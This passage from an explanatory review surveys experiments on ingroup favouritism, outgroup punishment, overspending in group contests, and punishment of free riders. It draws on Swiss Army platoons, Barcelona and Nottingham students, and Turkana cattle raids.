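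Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, repeated the test with 133 students in all-male or all-female groups. Each player had 100 yen and decided how much to give a partner, who received double that amount. Under common knowledge, men gave insiders about 14 yen more than they gave a partner whose group they did not know, and women gave about 10 yen more. Neither sex gave outsiders less than they gave that partner. Under private knowledge, women treated insiders and outsiders the same. Men still gave insiders more, although they did not expect insiders to give more than outsiders would.

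Expected favours cannot explain the men's choices, which is a problem for the theory. The choices are not evidence of spite, however, because even under private knowledge men did not give outsiders significantly less than they gave a partner of unknown group. The experiment also does not firmly establish that men and women respond differently to private knowledge. The bias among men did not shrink significantly when knowledge became private, but the 92 non-student participants in *Test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation* (Mifune and Yamagishi, 2015) favoured insiders only under common knowledge. Those who were more afraid of being judged badly showed more bias.

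Chen and Li's participants favoured insiders even without the chat, when they had not talked to or helped one another. This does not answer Yamagishi, because both players still knew which group the other belonged to and so could still expect favours. Harris, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Is it a Norm to Favour Your Own Group?*, tried to prevent such expectations more directly. Members of one group chose how to divide money between the other members and an outgroup, and the experimenters then picked one person's choice at random. That person received a fixed payment, and the outgroup made no decisions.

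Members favoured their group less when it had two members instead of four. This counts against the explanation that they favoured it mainly in the hope that the person picked would do the same for them. That hope should have led to more favouritism in the smaller group, where each member had a better chance of being picked. However, people may also feel differently about a group of two.

A more recent study supports the theory with a game in which a selfish person's best choice depends on what the partner does. In *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) had 287 people in Japan choose between a safe 100 yen and a cooperative option that paid 200 yen if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. Participants cooperated 78% of the time with insiders, 71% with strangers and 66% with outsiders. They also expected the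 most cooperation from insiders and the least from outsiders. Those who expected more cooperation from insiders than from outsiders were much more likely to favour insiders, while how much they valued each group's welfare made no difference.

Imagawa and colleagues asked about expectations only after each choice, so participants may have adjusted their answers to match what they had done. Participants cooperated less with outsiders than with strangers, which surprised the researchers, who suggest it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a label can make people treat outsiders worse out of distrust, without any wish to harm them. None of these tests with private knowledge involved punishment, so we cannot tell from them whether people spare offenders from their own group for the same reason.

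### Three weeks in a platoon

People who live and work together differ in many ways from people who only share a label, and often they have chosen each other. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012), in *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, avoided this problem by studying officer candidates in the Swiss Army, which randomly assigns them to platoons for a four-week course. The platoons did not compete for evaluations or anything else, but their members spent the whole working day together and sought each other out off duty.

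In the third week, 228 of the candidates took part in an experiment grouped by platoon, and another 230 were grouped by the last digit of their social security number, which is random. All were men. Some played the same prisoner's dilemma Schiller and colleagues used, with 20 points to keep or pass on. Others were observers with 70 points, who could spend up to 10 to punish one of the players at the usual rate of one to three. Everyone was anonymous, and the results arrived by post only after the course had ended and the platoons had dissolved, so nobody had to worry about their reputation in the platoon.

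The table compares the two kinds of group. The last two rows show how many more points observers spent on punishing defectors.

| Effect of group membership | Shared digit | Shared platoon |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with insiders | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Extra punishment if the defector was an outsider | About 1.5 points | None |
| Extra punishment if the victim was an insider | None | 1.4 points |

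The 10-point difference in cooperation among men who shared a digit was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two kinds of group. Candidates in both kinds of group cooperated equally often with outsiders, so life in a platoon seems to have made them more cooperative with insiders without making them less cooperative with others.

Punishment, by contrast, differed between the two kinds of group. With mere labels, observers punished defectors from their own group less, as Chen and Li's participants did. In platoons, they punished defectors from both groups alike, but punished more when the victim belonged to their own platoon, as Bernhard and colleagues had found among clans in Papua New Guinea. The difference between labels and platoons in how observers treated defectors from their own group was statistically significant (p = 0.03), while the evidence that social ties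 made the victim's group matter more was weaker (p = 0.08). Neither kind of group led observers to punish cooperators more for being outsiders.

Goette and colleagues suggest that ties work through empathy, with observers who know their platoon feeling a member's loss more strongly but losing sympathy for a member who defects. The researchers did not measure empathy. The candidates also expected more cooperation from their own platoon than from others, so a defector from their own platoon may have disappointed them more.

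### Loyalty to victims without ties

Butler and colleagues doubted that observers need real ties to feel for a victim. Their students in Rome drew red or blue chips from a bag, received pens of the same colour and sat on opposite sides of the room. A dictator with €30 could split it equally with the recipient or keep €22. An observer with €15 then stated the most they would pay to take one euro from an unfair dictator. The experimenters drew a price between zero and one euro, and the observer paid it only if it was no higher than the stated amount. Observers had no reason to lie, since understating the amount could prevent a punishment they wanted and overstating it could make them pay more than the punishment was worth to them. The punishment was also too small to restore equality or make unfairness unprofitable, so the stated amount mostly reflects how wrong the observer thought the act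 was.

| Dictator | Insider as victim | Outsider as victim |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | €0.33 | €0.39 |
| Outsider | €0.47 | €0.40 |

Observers would pay 14 cents more to punish an outsider who had cheated an insider than to punish an insider who had cheated another insider. Butler and colleagues explain this by empathy. If both players are insiders, an observer sympathises with the victim but also with the dictator, who does not want to be punished. If only the victim is an insider, the observer sympathises only with the victim. However, observers would also pay slightly more to punish an insider who had cheated an outsider than one who had cheated another insider, although the empathy explanation implies that they should pay least in that case.

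These results conflict less with the Swiss Army results than they seem to. In Rome, observers would pay more to punish when the victim was an insider, but only if the dictator was an outsider. Averaged over both kinds of dictator, they would pay about 40 cents whichever group the victim came from. This matches the Swiss Army result for men who shared a digit, where the victim's group also made no difference. Goette and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of the victim's group depended on the offender's group, but with only about 30 observers for each combination, they could easily have missed such a dependence.

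Another 96 students played the game without groups and were willing to pay an average of 31 cents, almost the same as when everyone was an insider. The labels therefore seem to have made observers harsher when an outsider was involved, not more lenient toward insiders. This also supports the suspicion that people without labels treat everyone in the room as part of their group.

### When platoons compete

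*Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2010) tested the added effect of rivalry by comparing the 228 candidates from the platoon experiment with 297 others whose platoons competed for a bonus. Each member of the platoon with the highest average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma would receive 20 points, worth 5 Swiss francs. Cooperating also cost 20 points, so a selfish player still had no reason to cooperate. The researchers determined the winner before subtracting any punishment, so the observers knew that punishing an outsider could not help their platoon win.

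Competition widened the gap between cooperation with insiders and cooperation with outsiders from just under 20 percentage points to 36, but did not make players cooperate less with outsiders. It affected punishment very differently. The next table shows how many more points observers spent punishing an outsider than an insider who had made the same choice, when the other player had cooperated.

| What the player did | No competition | Competition |
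|---|---|---|
| Defected | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Cooperated | −0.1 | 2.9 |

The statistical model predicts that, under competition, observers would spend between 4 and 5 of their 10 points punishing an outsider who had cooperated, but fewer than 2 punishing an insider who had cooperated. Observers also punished less selectively under competition, spending only 0.7 points more on defectors than on cooperators, compared with 2.8 more without competition.

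This is some of the clearest evidence of outgroup spite in these experiments. The observers paid to hurt people who had done nothing wrong, though neither they nor their platoon could gain from it. Resentment of outsiders for helping a rival platoon earn more may explain part of this, but observers were also harsher on outsiders who had helped the observer's own side by cooperating with a member of the observer's platoon. Goette and colleagues link the result to Choi and Bowles's model, in which hostility benefits a group by weakening its competitors. Hostility could not benefit the observers' platoon here, so if the model explains the result, the observers must have been acting on a general inclination that competition brought out.

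The men in this experiment had both social ties and a rival group, so it does not show whether a bonus would have the same effect on people who share only a label. The football fans and party supporters who punished cooperative rivals in Schiller and colleagues' experiment also cared about their groups and had a history of rivalry. A milder bias may not require open competition. Molenmaker and colleagues found one among Leiden students whose two fields of study were not competing for anything.

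## Why groups outspend individuals in contests

The Swiss platoons could win their bonus only by earning more than their rivals. In a group contest, two sides spend money on beating each other, and neither gets that money back, even if it wins. Lobbying, lawsuits and wars have roughly this structure. In experiments, individuals and groups both spend more than the equilibrium amount, and groups overspend by more. Hostility could explain this, but so could loyalty to teammates, a love of winning or mistakes.

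### The Tullock contest

Economists usually model a contest between groups as a lottery, following a 1980 paper by Gordon Tullock. Each side buys tickets for one token each, and its chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. A side with 300 tickets against 100 has a 75% chance of winning. Players keep any tokens they do not spend.

Suppose each member of the winning side receives 1,000 tokens. One more ticket raises the first side's chance of winning by about *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)², so it brings the buyer an expected 1,000*Y*/(*X* + *Y*)² tokens. A selfish player keeps buying as long as this is more than the one token a ticket costs. When each side has bought 250 tickets, the next one raises the chance of winning by 250/500², or 0.001, which is worth one token. Nobody then gains by buying more or fewer, so equilibrium spending is 250 tokens per side.

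The theory predicts the same spending whatever the size of the groups. Each member of a group of four also receives 1,000 tokens for winning and pays for their own tickets, so once the group has bought 250, no member wants to buy another. The theory does not predict who buys the tickets. Each member could buy about 62, or one could buy all 250 while the other three spend nothing. When an individual faces a group of four, each side should also spend 250.

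Taken together, the two sides waste all this money. If each bought a single ticket, their chances would still be equal and they would keep almost all of it.

### What groups and individuals spent

In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010), participants played this contest for 20 rounds. The contests were between two individuals, an individual and a group of four, or two groups of four. In sessions without punishment between teammates, groups spent an average of 1,035 tokens per round and individuals spent 498. At those averages, a group would beat an individual about two times in three, although the theory predicts equal chances.

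Much of the gap disappeared with experience. In the last five rounds, groups spent 642 tokens and individuals 448, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.127). The remaining gap of 194 tokens may still have been real. People who play together for 20 rounds influence one another, so contest experiments yield few independent observations and could easily miss a difference of that size. But a fixed hatred of the other side, even if it explained groups' high average spending, would not explain why they cut their spending so much.

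Whether groups are more wasteful than individuals depends on the yardstick. The next table uses approximate averages for contests between equal sides.

| | Groups of four | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per side, relative to equilibrium | 410% | 200% |
| Total prize for the winning side | 4,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Spending by both sides, as a share of the prize | 50% | 100% |

Groups wasted twice as much as individuals relative to equilibrium, but only half as much relative to the prize. Two competing individuals together spent about as much as the winner received. The two measures differ because the prize for a group is four times as large, while equilibrium spending is the same. Comparing spending with equilibrium shows how far people depart from selfish behaviour, but a group that spends four times the equilibrium amount may still be competing for a prize worth the cost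 to its members.

### Why loyalty and spite look the same

A short calculation from the standard model shows why spending alone cannot reveal the motive. Suppose that players put a weight of 1 on their own money, a weight *a* on each teammate's money and a weight *s* on lowering each opponent's. (These weights resemble those in the formula by Böhm and colleagues, but here each teammate and each opponent counts separately.) For a member of a group of four, victory is then worth

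1,000 + 3 × 1,000*a* + 4 × 1,000*s*

because it gives 1,000 tokens to the member and to each of three teammates, and keeps 1,000 from each of four opponents. The member still pays only for their own tickets. Since equilibrium spending is a quarter of what victory is worth to each member, each group spends 250(1 + 3*a* + 4*s*). An individual has no teammates and one opponent, and so spends 250(1 + *s*).

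| Weight on each teammate (*a*) | Weight on lowering each opponent (*s*) | Spending by a group of four | Spending by an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1,000 | 344 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 438 |

Groups are predicted to spend 1,000 tokens if their members care about their teammates as much as themselves and have nothing against their opponents. The prediction is the same if members care nothing for their teammates but would give up three tokens to make an opponent lose four. Groups actually spent 1,035 tokens, which is close to both predictions.

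Contests between individuals seem to offer a way to estimate spite separately, because loyalty plays no part in them. If spite alone made individuals spend 498 tokens, *s* would be about 1. With the same spite towards each opponent and no loyalty, groups would spend about 1,240 tokens, which is more than they actually spent. On this reading, groups outspend individuals because they have more opponents to hurt, and no special hostility between groups is needed to explain the difference.

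But individuals may also enjoy winning. If winning itself were worth another 1,000 tokens to each player, individuals would spend 500 without any ill will. Groups would also spend 500, since each member would count only their own enjoyment. A weight of about 0.7 on each teammate would then raise group spending to 1,035, but so would a weight of about 0.5 on lowering each opponent's earnings. A researcher who knows only how much individuals and groups spent cannot tell which explanation is right.

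The calculation assumes that all players have the same weights, neither like nor dislike risk, correctly predict what others will spend and treat every round separately. Heine and Riedl (2025), in *Let's (Not) Escalate This! Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest*, point out that people who dislike risk should spend less than the equilibrium amount under the usual assumptions. Dislike of risk therefore makes the overspending harder to explain.

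### Who spends the most

If spite drove the spending, unkind people might spend the most. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) tested this with 128 students in Barcelona in *Parochial altruism in inter-group conflicts*. The students first played a single prisoner's dilemma, in which they stated what they would do if the other player cooperated and if the other player defected. About 48% would cooperate only with a cooperator, 3% would always cooperate and 47% would always defect. The students did not learn the results until the end of the experiment, so a bad experience in the first game could not affect the second.

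The students then formed groups of four and played 20 rounds of a contest for 2,000 units, which the winning group shared equally. Each student had 1,000 units per round to spend. Abbink and colleagues compared the spending with three benchmarks:

- **Selfish players** would spend 125 units per group.
- **Players who wanted the most for their own group** would spend 500.
- **Players who wanted the largest lead over the other group** would spend 1,000.

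In the sessions without punishment, groups began near the third benchmark and ended near the second. Students who were willing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma spent more on the contest than those who always defected (p = 0.035).

Abbink and colleagues conclude that general nastiness cannot explain the conflict, because the more cooperative students fought harder. Equal concern for everyone cannot explain it either. It would make a person spend less, because each victory takes the prize from four opponents and gives it to only three teammates. In the formula, a person who puts a weight of 0.5 on everyone else's earnings (*a* = 0.5, *s* = −0.5) spends half as much as a selfish one. If concern for others made the cooperative students spend, they must have cared more about their teammates than about their opponents.

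Such favouritism need not involve any wish to hurt the other group. The prisoner's dilemma measured how students treated an unspecified partner, not how they felt about the other group. By the last rounds, groups were spending about what loyalty alone would predict. At the start they spent more than could benefit the group, but inexperience rather than hostility might explain this. Abbink and colleagues base their case for hostility mainly on other sessions, in which students punished teammates for spending too little.

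*Coopetition in group contest* (Kiss, Rosa-Garcia and Zhukova, 2019) also found that people who contributed more to a public goods game spent more in group contests. But a standard measure of how much people value others' earnings did not predict their spending. Some people who spent a lot in both games may have been confused about their own interests rather than generous.

Heine and Riedl provide evidence that people respond to what their teammates do. Their experiment, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2026, involved 360 participants in Maastricht. Groups of four competed for a prize of 480 tokens for each member of the winning group, so equilibrium spending was 120 per group. In some groups, one randomly chosen member spent first, and the others saw how much before deciding. A selfish leader would spend nothing, because the other three would then have reason to spend the whole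 120. If the leader spent 120, selfish teammates would spend nothing.

Followers spent more when their leader had spent more. This fits the conditional cooperation of the Barcelona students better than hatred of the opponents, who were the same whatever the leader did. Followers may also have copied the leader because they were unsure what to do. In some sessions, leaders received the whole prize to divide as they liked, and they gave larger shares to followers who had spent more. Those followers had a selfish reason to spend, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of loyalty. Leaders generally raised spending, except when the two groups' leaders could talk to each other.

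Competition can also increase effort where neither side gains from the other's loss of effort. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a literature review, describes a 1993 field experiment by Erev and colleagues in which groups picked oranges. People whose group could win a bonus by outperforming another group picked 35% more. Their output tended to rise over time, while the output of people who shared their group's earnings without competing, or were paid for their own oranges, tended to fall. The bonus gave the competing groups a material reason to work harder, which can explain some of the increase without spite or loyalty.

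### Overspending without a group

People overspend even when there are no groups. Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2011), in *Rent seeking in groups*, found substantial overspending in contests between individuals, between groups, and between individuals and groups. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed contest experiments and calculated a median excess of 72% over equilibrium spending. Loyalty to teammates cannot explain overspending by individuals, so there must be another cause, which probably affects group members too.

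One possible explanation is that people enjoy winning. Researchers measure this by holding a contest for a prize worth nothing, in which a player who cares only about money would spend nothing. Some people spend anyway, and Sheremeta's review of group contests cites evidence that the joy of winning explains part of the overspending in contests between individuals. People may also spend out of spite, to finish ahead of their opponent, but spite is hard to distinguish from the joy of winning when one player's victory is always another's defeat.

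Error may also explain overspending. In an eight-part experiment, Sheremeta (2016) found support for mistakes, the joy of winning and the wish to be ahead as explanations, but impulsivity was the most important factor. Players also tend to overspend more when they have more money available, although the relationship may level off or reverse at high amounts. The comment *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments*, which reanalyses the data from Sheremeta's earlier review of the same title, finds this pattern compatible with a model in which people choose better options more often, but not always.

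Errors push spending upwards because there is much more room above the equilibrium than below it. In the Barcelona contest, each student could spend anything from 0 to 1,000 units, while equilibrium spending was 125 for the whole group. If one choice in ten were completely random, these choices would add an average of 200 units to a four-person group's spending (4 × 0.1 × 500). For an individual with the same budget, they would add 50. Teammates could not cut back in response because everyone chose at the same time.

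In a review of group contests, Sheremeta argues that individual competitiveness is unlikely to explain all the overspending by groups, because groups exceed equilibrium spending by much more than individuals do. This argument works only if the individual causes of overspending do not grow with the number of people. Random error does grow with the number of people, although the joy of winning does not in the standard model.

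### How groups share the prize

How much a selfish member should spend depends on how the winning group divides the prize. In most experiments, the winners share it equally, so a member who spends nothing still receives a full share if the group wins. Some researchers instead divide it in proportion to what each member spent. In the three studies in Sheremeta's review that compare the two rules directly, people spent more under the proportional rule, as the theory predicts. Material incentives therefore affect spending, even though people spend more than those incentives justify.

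Kiss and colleagues tried the opposite rule, under which members who spent more received a smaller share of the prize. Spending nothing was then best both for each selfish player and for all the players together. In two sessions of 14 four-person groups each, participants spent much less than under equal sharing, but still spent something. Competitive people spent more under this rule, although competitiveness did not predict spending under equal sharing.

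A loyal member would keep spending under this rule, because someone who values teammates' earnings as much as their own cares little about how the group divides the prize. A member who enjoyed winning would also keep spending. The result therefore counts against narrow self-interest, but several other motives could explain it. Competitiveness mattered only where spending was most costly to the spender, which suggests that a personal wish to win had some influence. The experiment did not show whether that wish included beating the other group or outdoing teammates.

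When a fixed prize is divided equally, each member of a larger group has less to gain, so in some models the smaller group wins more often. Political scientists and economists call this the group size paradox. All the experiments that Sheremeta reviews found the reverse. In one of them, groups of five beat groups of three more often than not, even when the prize was divided equally.

If members were fully loyal to their group, everyone would fight for the whole prize. This would remove the smaller group's advantage but would not give the larger group one. Something that grows with the number of people must also have contributed, such as errors or a habit of spending about the same amount whatever the size of one's group.

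### Contests without living opponents

Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025), in *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, tested loyalty and spite more directly by removing the people whom participants might want to help or hurt. The 180 participants were in groups of three, and each had 60 tokens per round. Every member of the winning group received 60 tokens, so equilibrium spending was 15 per group. Participants played a single contest, then 20 more rounds.

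In the first condition, everyone played against live opponents. In the second, each group faced the recorded decisions of a group from the first condition. Those earlier players had already received their pay, so losing cost them nothing. In the third condition, the teammates' decisions were also recorded, so participants could neither help nor hurt anyone, but they faced the same decisions as a player in the first condition had.

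The researchers also divided participants into Klee and Kandinsky supporters and always matched groups from opposite camps. They told only half of the participants about this. The table shows average spending per person in the 20 repeated rounds.

| Living players besides the participant | Camps concealed | Camps revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates and opponents | 14.90 | 15.64 |
| Teammates only | 14.36 | 15.05 |
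| Nobody | 14.83 | 15.50 |

Each group spent about 45 tokens, three times the equilibrium amount, whether its opponents were live or recordings. Each participant spent about half a token less against recordings (standard error about 0.7), which was not a significant difference. If spite had caused all the excess, spending against recordings should have fallen to about 7 tokens per group, the amount a selfish group would spend against opponents who spend 45.

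The last row is even harder to explain by feelings towards other people, because no one else could gain or lose from what a participant spent. Two recorded teammates were already spending about 30 tokens between them, against 45 from the opponents. At those averages, the first token a participant added would bring back an expected 0.48 tokens, so a selfish participant should have spent nothing, but participants spent 15 tokens a round. Joy of winning or error could explain this, but loyalty and spite could do so only if people felt them towards recordings.

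Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible. Participants knew that they were standing in for a member of a real group, and they may have played much as that person would have. An earlier experiment by Cox, with individuals, also found no overall difference when recordings replaced the opponents. Perhaps the method does not remove people's feelings about each other.

Living players affected some choices. Participants spent 5 tokens or less in 33% of decisions when everyone else was a recording, compared with 22% when everyone was alive. Average spending was the same, so other decisions must have been higher when everyone else was a recording. Among groups with living teammates but recorded opponents, people who had contributed a larger share of their group's spending were less satisfied with their group afterwards. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention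 to whether their teammates are doing their share when there is no living rival.

The groups were also artificial. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which spending rose when the organisers revealed the two sides' ethnicity but not when they called the sides green and blue. But they also cite a study in which political allegiance had no effect on competitive behaviour. The experiment with recordings therefore gives good reason to doubt that strangers overspend out of spite, but it cannot rule out spite between groups with a real grievance.

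### Choosing to fight and living with the result

In the experiments described so far, players could not choose whether to enter a contest. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, let players either fight over resources or take an alternative. People were more likely to choose to fight when they had a partner than when they were alone. The expected monetary gain from fighting was the same for individuals and pairs, so extra winnings cannot explain the difference. Having a partner may make a fight more enjoyable, or a loss easier to bear, without making people hate the opponent more.

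Fighting may also produce the feelings that observers assume caused it. *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* (Beekman, Cheung and Levely, 2014) describes an experiment in which groups of three played ten rounds of a Tullock contest, then ten rounds of a public goods game. The second game had a local account that benefited only a player's own group and a global account that benefited both groups. Some groups faced the same opponents in both games, others met a new group in the second, and a third set played the public goods game without a contest first.

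Groups that had fought each other cooperated more internally and less with each other than groups with no history. Making the global account more profitable significantly increased contributions to it when each group had fought someone else, but not when the two groups had fought each other. So bitterness towards a particular opponent seems to have mattered, and not just the experience of having fought.

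Beekman and colleagues interpret their results with a model much like the formula above, in which a contest raises the weight people put on insiders' earnings and lowers the weight they put on outsiders'. The lower weight need not be negative, since people who withhold help may only have stopped caring about outsiders. If a few rounds of fighting can change these weights, conflict may partly cause the loyalty and hostility measured after it. Such changes should also have raised spending during the contests, but groups in the experiments by Abbink and colleagues and by Chowdhury and colleagues spent less over time. Any growing hostility was too weak to offset what the players were learning about the cost of fighting.

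## Punishing members who do not contribute to the fight

In a group contest, every member of the winning side gets the prize, including those who spent nothing. A selfish member therefore hopes that teammates will pay for the fight. Economists call this free riding. It usually makes a group worse off, but in a contest it also limits wasteful spending. When each member of the winning group receives 1,000 tokens, two groups of four selfish players spend 250 tokens per group, while two groups of four fully loyal members spend 1,000 per group. Each group has a one-half chance of winning in both cases, so the extra spending is wasted. After paying for the contest, the free riders gain about 438 tokens each on average, and the loyal members gain 250.

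The same problem arises in war, where a fighter who hangs back is safer but still benefits if his side wins. *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* divides the problem into deciding whether to take part and making others take part. Punishment is one way to make others take part. If both sides use it successfully, neither gains an advantage and both lose more in the fight.

### Punishment between teammates

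Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, an earlier version of their 2010 article, tested the effect of punishment at the University of Nottingham. Sixty-four students played the contest between groups of four without punishment, and another 64 played it with punishment. Each round of the second version had four steps:

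1. Each member received 1,000 tokens and decided how many to spend on the contest.
2. Members saw how much each teammate had spent, and the other group's total.
3. A lottery wheel picked the winning group.
4. Members could spend up to 500 tokens on punishing teammates, who lost three tokens for each one spent. They could not punish opponents.

The groups stayed the same for 20 rounds, and each member had a fixed number, so teammates could recognise a persistent free rider without learning that person's identity.

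Standard theory predicts that each group will spend 250 tokens whether or not its members can punish. In the last round, a selfish player has no reason to pay to punish anyone. Everyone can foresee this, so a threat to punish in the 19th round is not credible either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The table shows what groups actually lost, as a percentage of the predicted 250 tokens.

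| Losses relative to equilibrium spending | All 20 rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 409% | 257% |
| With punishment, contest spending only | 657% | 612% |
| With punishment, including its cost | 896% | 869% |

In the last five rounds, groups that could punish spent an average of 1,530 tokens on the contest, compared with 642 for groups that could not (p = 0.006). Groups without punishment cut their spending as they gained experience, but spending in groups with punishment was not significantly lower in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

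Punishment cost each group roughly another 600 tokens per round. Over all 20 rounds, two opposing groups together lost an average of about 4,480 tokens per round competing for a prize worth 4,000. If nobody had spent anything, nobody would have won the prize, but each player would have been about 60 tokens per round better off on average.

Contest spending varied widely around the averages. In the last five rounds, the combined spending of two opposing groups ranged from 1,348 to 5,633 tokens. With only eight pairs of groups in each version, the experiment provides clearer evidence that punishment raised spending than of the size of the increase.

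### Who punished whom

Members punished teammates who had spent less than the group average, and the further below it someone was, the more they lost. The members who had spent the most did most of the punishing. Spending more than the average did not lead to extra punishment, although it wasted more money.

Punishment made members of the same group contribute more equally. Without it, a few people contributed much of the total throughout, and in the last five rounds the lowest contributor spent 12% as much as the highest. With punishment, the lowest contributor spent 52% as much.

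Free riding was cheap to punish. If both groups spent 1,530 tokens, a member who held back one more could expect to gain about 0.84 tokens. Teammates could cancel that gain by spending 0.28 tokens on punishment.

This harshness toward insiders is not evidence of the black sheep effect, because players could not punish an outsider for the same behaviour.

### Retribution, deterrence and hostility

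Abbink and colleagues found that each member used about 40 tokens per round on punishment throughout, and 42 in the last five rounds. In other experiments, punishment often drops at the end. Members who punished only to make teammates spend more in future should have punished less as the end approached, and not at all in the final round. The steady punishment therefore suggests that many punishers wanted retribution, or had got into the habit of punishing.

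Retribution can still deter members from withholding contributions. Because punishment came after the spending decision, members who expected angry teammates to punish them had a reason to contribute even in the last round. A threat to punish in that round would not have been credible from someone who cared only about future earnings.

Punishers did not make their groups richer. When both groups spend 1,530 tokens, one more token raises the four members' combined expected winnings by only about 0.65 tokens. Even if the other group had spent only 642 tokens, a group that raised its spending from 642 to 1,530 would have won 70% of the time, but each member's expected gain would have fallen from about 340 tokens to 322, before subtracting the cost of any punishment.

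In a later experiment by Abbink and colleagues in Barcelona, each unit spent on punishment removed ten from a teammate. Punishment again greatly increased contest spending (p = 0.002), and on average the two groups together spent more than the prize was worth. High contributors again punished low contributors, although the spending they enforced was already too high to benefit their own group. The researchers argue that only a wish to hurt the other group can explain this punishment.

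Anger at free riders is a plausible alternative explanation. Someone who has paid heavily for a shared prize may resent a teammate who gets the same share for almost nothing, whatever they feel about the opponents. People punish free riders in much the same way in public goods games, which have no opposing group. Players may also not have realised that extra spending was making their group poorer, since this takes some mathematics to work out. Experimenters could test the hostility explanation by replacing the opponents with recorded decisions, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, and seeing whether players punish their teammates less.

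### Enforcement as an amplifier

In Fehr and Gächter's influential 2000 public goods experiment, members could pay to punish one another, and here too they mostly punished those who had contributed less than the rest of the group. But in a public goods game, such punishment tends to make the group better off. If the experimenter doubles every contribution, a free rider who starts contributing 20 tokens makes the group as a whole 20 tokens richer. In a contest, the same 20 tokens buy a slightly better chance of taking a fixed prize from the other group, and the two groups together end up 20 tokens poorer.

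The benefit of sanctions in public goods games seems fairly reliable. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* reports that seven laboratories repeated a 2006 experiment in which participants chose between groups with and without sanctions. Members of groups with sanctions could reward cooperators and punish defectors. The original result met all the criteria for replication in five laboratories. Most participants there joined groups with sanctions, where they cooperated more and earned more on average. The other two laboratories found weaker results in the same direction.

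Punishing members who do not contribute strengthens whatever a group is already doing. It can help people maintain an irrigation canal or a militia, and the punishers may feel equally justified in both cases. Whether outsiders suffer depends on what the group expects of its members.

Penalties can also reduce fighting if they fall on the people who spend the most. Yu and Zheng (2025), in *Revenge or collusion*, added payoff deductions to a contest between teams. Deductions aimed at the top spender or at the whole team significantly reduced the targeted team's spending, although theory predicted no change. When the deductions fell on the top spender and depended on how much the two sides had spent, combined spending fell slightly. They also found that adding to payoffs may reduce spending less than deducting the same amount.

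### Whether later experiments agree

The Barcelona experiment repeated the result with different students and a cheaper punishment, but the same four researchers ran it. *Reward and punishment in a team contest* (Heine and Strobel, 2020), an experiment by other researchers, gives only partial support. Players could reward or punish teammates, both in a contest and in a version without a rival team. Rewards, as opposed to punishment, led to higher contributions to the contest. Players also spent significantly more on rewarding teammates than on punishing them.

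This result conflicts with the claim that punishment reliably escalates a contest, but not with the broader point about enforcement, since a group can encourage its members to overspend by thanking heavy spenders as well as by fining the others. Heine and Riedl's experiment also suggests this, because some leaders gave larger shares of the prize to followers who had spent more. The very large effect of punishment has much less independent support.

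### Cowards and deserters among the Turkana

Players in laboratory experiments risk a few pounds, so it matters whether people also use punishment to sustain real fighting. The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied cattle raids by the Turkana, East African herders with no central political authority. According to *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), a news report that includes the abstract of their paper, they interviewed 118 men and gathered information on 88 recent raids. Raiding parties contained several hundred warriors, most of whom were not relatives or everyday companions.

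At least one man deserted before the fighting in 43% of the raids, and in 45% someone behaved badly enough during the raid to deserve punishment. Because the raiding parties were large, most warriors could still have done what their companions expected. The community could fine cowards and deserters, or tie them to a tree and beat them.

Mathew and Boyd conclude that punishment at least partly sustains the raids. They show that the Turkana punish free riders, but they had no comparable raids without punishment, so they could not tell how many men would stay home if nobody punished them. Warriors also have other reasons to go, such as capturing livestock.

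Punishing a coward creates a free-rider problem of its own, because everyone benefits from a braver raiding party while the punisher risks making an enemy. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, studied how the Turkana deal with this problem. A man is punished mainly by his age-mates, a close group born within four to seven years of one another. Mathew told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who saw someone act like a coward on a raid, and varied what the warrior did next.

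People disapproved of a warrior who let a coward go unpunished, but they disapproved even more of one who punished too severely or punished an innocent man. They were also more likely to consider a punishment wrong if someone acted alone without consulting others, or if the punishers did not belong to the group responsible. They disapproved more of retaliation against a deserved punishment than against an undeserved one.

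The stories were hypothetical, and Mathew heard of no one being directly punished for failing to punish a coward. Criticism and a damaged reputation may be enough. The Turkana rules also differ from those in the Nottingham experiment, where each player punished anonymously and without needing anyone else's agreement. Punishment there may have been more wasteful than in a community that has to agree on it first. However, the Turkana rules protect the accused warrior and do not protect the people whose cattle he set out to take.

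Many societies raid without such penalties. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that men in small-scale societies can usually stay at home, and often drop out before a raid begins. A few enthusiasts do much of the fighting. Of 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so only once, while one man had taken part in 16. The enthusiasts resemble the heavy spenders in the Nottingham groups without punishment. A group can therefore fight without coercing its members, but punishment may let it fight on a much larger scale.

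### Groups that restrain their own fighters

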